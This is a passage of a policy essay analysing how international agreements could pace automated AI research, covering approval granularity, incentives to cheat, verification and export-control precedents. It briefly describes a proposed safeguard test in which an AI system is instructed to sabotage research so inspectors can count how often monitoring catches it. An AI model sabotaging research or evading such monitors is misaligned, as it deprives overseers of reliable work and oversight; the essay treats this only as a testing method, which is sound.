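Defenders of program authorization can reply that step-by-step approval can just as easily become a formality, as it did in Japan's JARPA II whaling program. Japan issued new permits every year, but this did not lead it to reconsider the original targets, which each permit repeated however few whales the ships had caught. The government suspended humpback hunting from 2007, yet its annual permits still allowed 50 humpbacks.

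AI research would put far more pressure on the approver than whaling did. Chan and colleagues point out that automated researchers produce more experiments and decisions for people to review in the same time. If agents made the hypothetical laboratory ten times faster, its single reviewer would have 49 minutes for each decision instead of eight hours. The reviewer would probably start approving routine applications on sight, and might approve a dangerous one that looked routine.

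The objection is strong against requiring approval for every small experiment. It is weaker against requiring approval for training runs and internal use of new models, because those requests stay few enough for reviewers to read unless they also become more frequent. Even approval without real review leaves dated records that help inspectors notice a problem.

Inspectors can test either kind of approval. Chan and colleagues suggest instructing an AI system to sabotage research in a controlled experiment and counting how often the company's safeguards detect it. Inspectors could test human approvers in the same way by slipping in applications with a serious hidden flaw, such as a summary that omits the internet access given to a training run's agents. If an approver signs most of these applications, the approval is a formality, whether each application covers ten days of work or ninety.

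## Whether one common approval rule would reduce the incentive to defect

An approver can pass every such test and still let each approval cover far more work than a rival's approver does. Much of State A's incentive to defect comes from that difference, so an obvious remedy is a common, binding rule that sets how much work one approval can cover for every party.

The argument for a common approval rule has four steps. First, states that approve different amounts of work at a time do research at different paces. Second, the slower state loses ground, which tempts it to loosen its reading of the rule or leave the agreement. Third, a common rule removes the difference in pace and therefore the temptation. Fourth, the parties can check that everyone applies the same rule. The first two steps hold up fairly well in the running example, as long as approvals rather than a shortage of chips set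 the pace. The last two need much more qualification.

### What each side gets from a common rule

A loses 2.8 months a year to B because A approves step by step and B by program. In the earlier calculation, this left A with a net gain of 2.4 points from signing, while B gained 14.6. If both had to approve step by step, neither would fall behind the other, and with equal paperwork each would gain 8 points. A would no longer be a reluctant member that leaves as soon as it values its lead more highly.

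A common rule would also reduce how much A needs to trust B. In the assurance game, a burden of 0.5 meant that A had to be 75 percent sure of B's restraint. If 0.3 of that burden comes from losing ground to B, a common rule would leave a burden of 0.2, and A would need to be only 60 percent sure.

This disadvantages B, which has to accept staying seven months behind. An agreement that preserves the leader's advantage is worth less to the follower. In the main example in Gan's paper on agreements between countries, each state would win half of the strategic control in an open race, and cooperation can hold until month 18.9 of a pause. If the leader would win 55 percent, the follower has less to gain from cooperating, and cooperation can hold only until month 10.8. At 60 percent, it ends before month 3.

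Letting the lead disappear causes a different problem, because a secret program between two level states puts the cheat ahead at once. Gan finds that an agreement between equals can last until month 12.4 if a 12-month lead would be decisive, but can't start at all if a six-month lead would be. Under unequal approvals, A and B draw level after 30 months, so a common rule preserves the lead for longer.

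How much longer A's lead would be under the common rule depends on how B makes progress. Approvals slow B's own research, but B may not need approval to copy A's published methods or train on the outputs of A's models. Suppose B gets 80 percent of its speed from A and the common rule holds both states' own research to a pace of 0.67. Under Gan's equations for constant speeds, A's lead settles at about 4.7 months, compared with 4.3 if B approves by program, so the common rule would protect very little of it.

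### Racing laboratories under one limit

Gan's other paper has the most detailed numbers on what a common rule could achieve, though for companies and not for states. In its model, three companies each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Arriving early improves a company's chance of a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. When they race, each puts in 50 percent, the takeoff takes 18 months, and the risk of catastrophe is 75 percent. The single share that would be best for the three companies together is 0.06 percent, which stretches the takeoff to 69 months and cuts the risk to about 6 percent. Requiring every company to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 would lower the risk to 4.1 percent under the common rule and to 54 percent if the companies race.

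The race is so fast because each company gains from its own speed but shares the danger with the others. Arriving a month sooner is worth 2.75 percent of a company's expected payoff, of which 0.25 comes from being paid earlier and 2.5 from better odds of winning the prize. Each company counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds, so it accepts another month of delay only if that month cuts the danger by at least 8.25 points, three times 2.75, on a scale where 139 points correspond to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, all three slow down together, so nobody's odds of winning change, and together they count the whole danger. A month of delay is then worthwhile if it cuts the danger by at least 0.25 points.

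One company acting alone reduces the risk much less. If it cuts its share to 0.06 percent, its rivals slow only from 50 percent to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. This reduction is 27 percent of what the same limit achieves when it binds all three companies. Gan expects the White House Accord not to slow the race, because it leaves each company free to choose its speed.

The model doesn't show that companies race this fast, because Gan assumed the 18 months and the 75 percent and set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would choose 50 percent. The 69 months and the 6 percent follow from the model, but only given those inputs. If full-speed development carried a 25 percent risk, the common rule would lower the risk to 3.8 percent. If it carried a risk below about 12 percent, no strength of contest would make companies race at the assumed speed.

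Gan's common rule is also far stricter than any approval procedure, since it nearly stops research. State A's approvals are closer to a case in which three companies all cut their research share to 25 percent, which slows research to 71 percent of full speed and lowers the risk only from 75 to 66 percent. Delay alone therefore adds little safety at this strictness, though approvals could lower the risk further if they stopped dangerous experiments, which the model does not include.

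The main advantage of states acting together is that they can sustain restraint for longer. In Gan's model of two countries, a 12-month pause lowers the global risk to 27 percent if both take part and to 29 percent if only the leader does. If the leader paused alone for longer, the follower would overtake it, but a joint pause of 24 months lowers the risk to 7 percent. The risk after that joint pause is 79 percent, however, if the first country to finish the takeoff does not end the danger in both.

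### The reward for cheating

A common approval rule keeps a complying state from falling behind, but the state can still get ahead by cheating, and it gains more from cheating when the rule is stricter.

| Arrangement | Ground A loses to B in a year | A's gain from six months of secret cheating | B's gain from the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| A approves step by step, B by program | 2.8 months | 2 months | 0.6 months |
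| Both approve step by step | None | 2 months | 2 months |
| Both approve by program | None | 0.6 months | 0.6 months |
| Both approve by program, with a separate five-day decision on internal use | None | 0.9 months | 0.9 months |

A common step-by-step rule leaves A with as much to gain from cheating as before and more than triples what B could gain. A common program rule cuts A's potential gain by more than two-thirds. The choice of a common granularity therefore matters as much as having one. The last row looks like the best trade-off of the four, because it keeps a separate decision at the point where a new model starts to help build its successor and adds only about a week and a half to what either state could gain by cheating.

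Similarly, according to Gan, each month of head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 1.08, whether the companies are racing or following a common rule.

Whether states defect for the remaining reward depends on what they want. A government that only fears falling behind has no reason to cheat once its rival moves at the same pace, provided it trusts the rival to comply. A government that wants a decisive lead still has the same reason to cheat. A common rule can therefore keep an assurance game from becoming a prisoner's dilemma, but it can't remove a prisoner's dilemma that comes from wanting a lead.

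### The same steps with different delays

A common approval rule can still cause very different delays. If A and B both require approval for every 10-day step, but A's regulator takes five days to answer and B's answers the same day, A spends four months a year waiting.

A deadline for reviews would help. If regulators had to answer within two days, A would lose only two months a year. The parties could also set a minimum, so that a regulator who signs at once has to hold the answer back. With a minimum of three days and a maximum of five, A would lose at most 1.2 months a year. But a minimum would sometimes delay harmless experiments for no safety reason. Silence can't count as consent, so to enforce the deadline the parties would probably have to publish each regulator's waiting times and rely on embarrassment.

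Deadlines don't help when one laboratory is more automated than the other. If Laboratory X takes two days per step and Laboratory Y takes ten, one approval would have to cover five of X's steps to slow both laboratories by the same proportion. Each of X's steps would then get less scrutiny than each of Y's, so parties with unequally automated laboratories can equalize either delay or scrutiny, but not both.

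Sorting work by risk reduces this conflict. The parties could let laboratories log small experiments without approval, require approval for each large training run, and require a fuller review before anyone uses a new model for research. The hypothetical laboratory would then need four decisions a quarter. If A's regulator took five days over each and B's took two, A would lose 1.2 months a year relative to B, compared with two months if the same regulators had to approve every 10-day step.

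In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in a letter to prepare to "pace" automated AI research. A report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, takes a similar approach. It proposes naming the research activities likely to pose severe risks and setting a threshold for each. A company that crossed a threshold would get incentives to move chips and staff into serving customers, building applications or making further automation safer. One of IFP's criteria for any policy is that it should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries. Nobody has agreed on such thresholds yet, and once they exist, laboratories will have a reason to split large projects into pieces that fall below them.

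The parties could also agree on a common floor and let each state be stricter. If the floor were the four decisions a quarter, with five-day waits, and A went on approving every 10-day step, A would lose 1.8 months a year to B. A could end that loss at any time by dropping to the floor, without breaking the agreement, so a floor would turn some defections into legal policy changes. Most states would probably adopt the floor eventually, so it would have to be strict enough on its own.

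### Rules that inspectors can check

Finally, the argument requires that the parties can check compliance. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) outlines workable ways to verify international AI agreements but expects technical and political barriers in some areas, particularly detailed rules for mobile devices such as AI-enabled weapons. Harack adds that research and policy work now could make later verification cheaper and less of a security concern. Under an approval rule, large training runs on declared chips are much easier to check than small experiments, as the earlier discussion of secret breaches suggested.

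Oil tanker rules show how much the choice of rule can matter. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, recount that international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea from 1954 to 1978. Tankers exceeded the limits many times over. In 1978, the International Maritime Organization began requiring separate ballast tanks instead. The tanks cost money and reduced cargo space, but compliance was almost perfect. A port could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, and each day of detention cost the operator about $20,000.

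A requirement for careful human review resembles the discharge limits because violations happen out of sight. Chips that cannot start a large training run without a signed approval would be closer to the ballast tanks. Inspectors could check that the chips have this lock, and a laboratory without it could lose access to new chips. But the lock does not exist at the necessary scale. IFP wants American agencies and companies to build prototypes, test equipment and a fully verifiable data center, which suggests that much work remains.

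### When one regulator approves what another refused

Even with the same steps and deadlines, regulators in different countries would judge some applications differently, and a government could help its laboratories by approving more often. Countries that export dangerous goods have long had this problem. If one country refuses to sell a factory's owner equipment that could also be used to make nerve gas, the buyer can try a supplier elsewhere, and the first country merely loses a sale.

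Two groups of exporting countries try to keep their members from undercutting one another's export refusals. The Australia Group, which formed in 1985 after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran, covers materials for chemical and biological weapons. The Nuclear Suppliers Group formed after India's 1974 nuclear test. In both groups, a member that refuses an export tells the other members in confidence. If another member then receives an application for essentially the same export, it consults the government that refused before approving it. It can still approve the sale, because each government keeps the final decision and the guidelines are not treaties. But it has to explain itself to its partners first, so a cautious government has less reason to fear that refusing will hand the business to a competitor.

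Persuasion can fail when a member badly wants a deal. China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004 and later agreed to build more reactors in Pakistan, a deal the group's rules would normally prohibit. China argued that an earlier arrangement covered the reactors and went ahead despite American objections.

AI regulators could exchange refusals in the same way. A regulator that turned down an experiment as too dangerous would notify the others, and any that received a similar application would consult it before deciding. This would address the worry that a laboratory gives up a risky idea only to see its rival try it. But experiments are harder to compare than orders for the same chemical reactor, because two experiments are rarely identical. A notice detailed enough for comparison would also reveal the laboratory's idea to rivals. The regulators could share only the type of danger, which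 would make the notices safer but less useful.

Sharing refusals would not speed up slow approvals, since a regulator that approves a request after five days has no refusal to report. Europe's single procedure for clinical trials dealt with both problems by giving one country the lead on a joint assessment, but the United States and China are unlikely to let each other assess their laboratories' plans. IFP recommends the smaller step of using the two governments' AI dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities.

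### Strict terms and small memberships

A strict common rule may also keep states out. The economist Scott Barrett studied environmental treaties that no outside authority can enforce. Such a treaty is self-enforcing when no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining. He found that these treaties can attract many members mostly when they achieve little beyond what countries would have done anyway. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer attracted nearly every country, partly because it restricted trade with non-members.

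Downs and colleagues are more skeptical about the Montreal Protocol and about high compliance rates in general. They were replying to scholars who had noticed that states usually keep their agreements without much enforcement and concluded that punishment hardly matters. Downs and colleagues compare this to judging school orchestras by counting wrong notes, when an orchestra that has stopped rehearsing can choose easier music. States choose their treaties too, and most treaties require them to change very little. Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done. By that measure they consider the Protocol shallow, because most of the emissions cuts came before states ratified it.

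In their model, two states with tariffs of 100 percent agree to cut them, and each can punish the other's cheating by raising tariffs again for a time. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. The threat of two periods of punishment is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, but even the threat of never cooperating again can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which they describe as the most ambitious arms control agreement ever, also had the most compliance problems. The American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* were closer to 36,000 tons than to the 33,000 the treaty allowed, and a Japanese cruiser was 20 percent over its announced size.

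If this is right, near-perfect compliance with a common program rule would be weak evidence that a common step-by-step rule would last. States would also have a reason to keep membership small. They could admit only states that will seldom need to defect, then set and enforce a stricter standard among themselves. Downs and colleagues think this may explain why many deep agreements have few members, but they say they don't know whether states have to choose between depth and breadth.

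Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, argues that the supposed trade-off between an agreement's breadth and its depth comes from assuming that every member must set its policy at an identical level. In Gilligan's model, members can set different levels, and for a broad class of problems an agreement can then add members without becoming shallower. Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, add that offering every state the same terms wastes incentives, because states' compliance costs differ. Tailored agreements between pairs of states avoid this waste but take more negotiating, since ten states would need 45 of them.

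Gilligan's result counts against a common rule for AI, because a common rule is the case in which breadth and depth conflict. But in a race, the difference in strictness itself harms the stricter party. If A and B can set different levels, A again loses 2.8 months a year.

State C, the distant follower, is 24 months behind. By joining, it would lose 1.5 points a year under a step-by-step rule but only 0.8 under a program rule, so A and B could bring it in with about half the inducement. If they kept step-by-step approval for themselves and let C approve by program, C would need more than eight years to catch up. It therefore makes sense to insist on identical terms between close rivals and to offer easier terms to distant followers, with a promise to tighten them as the gap closes.

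A and B could even start without C. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* finds that a small coalition can grow large over time, although deep, narrow agreements outlast broad, shallow ones. How long two states can wait for the rest is uncertain. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, expect that if only the United States and China stopped, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. In the running example, C would need six years to catch up if A and B approved step by step, and 20 years if they approved by program.

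### Agreements that depend less on granularity

Other proposals would restrain AI research without making the size of an approval so important. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would limit the computing power used to train a model. In the AI Futures Project's Plan A scenario, the two leading states would pause under mutual inspection. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace expects no binding agreement soon and would have each country improve safety on its own.

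| Proposal | What the states agree to limit | Where approval granularity still matters | What each side can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Large training runs, and research that leads toward superintelligence | Training runs of medium size | Where AI chips are and what they are doing |
| Plan A | All frontier development during the pause | Hardly at all until the pause ends | Data centers that hold nearly all of each side's chips |
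| Sheehan | Nothing | Each state decides for itself | How seriously the other side's experts take a risk |

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. A ban involves no waiting time, so one regulator can't apply it faster than another. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the computing power this low limit would allow. For runs in the middle band, the draft would again have to say whether one approval covers a single run or a series. The draft's research ban is also harder to verify than its limits on training, because verification relies on interviews and whistleblowers as well as chips.

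A state that secretly ran its frontier research at full speed for six months would gain six months if other states had halted theirs, compared with two under step-by-step approval. The proposed halt therefore relies on making such a program very hard to hide, by tracking new chips from the factory and having intelligence agencies and police locate existing ones. Scher and colleagues think this would be technically sufficient if states did it today, but they concede that the political will does not exist and that the agreement would give up the American lead.

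Plan A, from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, has the same advantage and weakness. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, each country first declares its computing infrastructure, and the world pauses new training runs while governments negotiate. There is no global regulator. Each country regulates its own companies while the others verify what they do, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which estimates that verification would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center. If the deal broke down, each side could disable computing power that the other had built since the deal began.

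Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the aim is to have at least 98.5 percent of each side's chips in audited data centers. If returns to chips diminish as Gan assumes, a secret program using all of the remaining 1.5 percent would still run at about a sixth of the speed of an open program using half of a country's chips. In half a year it would gain about a month, not counting any disadvantage from working in secret. That is half of what A could gain by cheating on step-by-step approvals, but during a pause nobody else would be advancing.

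Gan describes Plan A's pause as lasting from 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, to 2040. That is more than three times as long as cooperation holds in Gan's main example, so Plan A would need much cheaper monitoring, or verified safety research that makes cooperation more valuable. Semafor wrote that the plan read "a bit like a fairy tale" because it needs leaders to set politics and personal interest aside. The AI Futures Project calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction.

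Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, proposes much less than a common approval rule. Each country would make its AI safer for the sake of its own security, whatever the other did, and the two would share some testing methods and warnings of new threats. Sheehan would accept giving a rival a technique that made its models 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, but would not loosen chip controls in exchange for safety promises. Neither country could defect from this arrangement, because it contains no common obligations.

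The arrangement could still make restraint easier. Sheehan argues that without information, leaders on each side will assume the other is sacrificing safety in a reckless race, and that talks between experts often reveal whether a government has thought seriously about a risk. In an assurance game, that information could give A the 60 or 75 percent confidence it needs. But parallel safety work would not speed up A's approvals or slow down B's, so A would keep losing 2.8 months a year for as long as it chose to be stricter. Sheehan admits that the approach might not be enough, and that the two countries would then have to adapt quickly.
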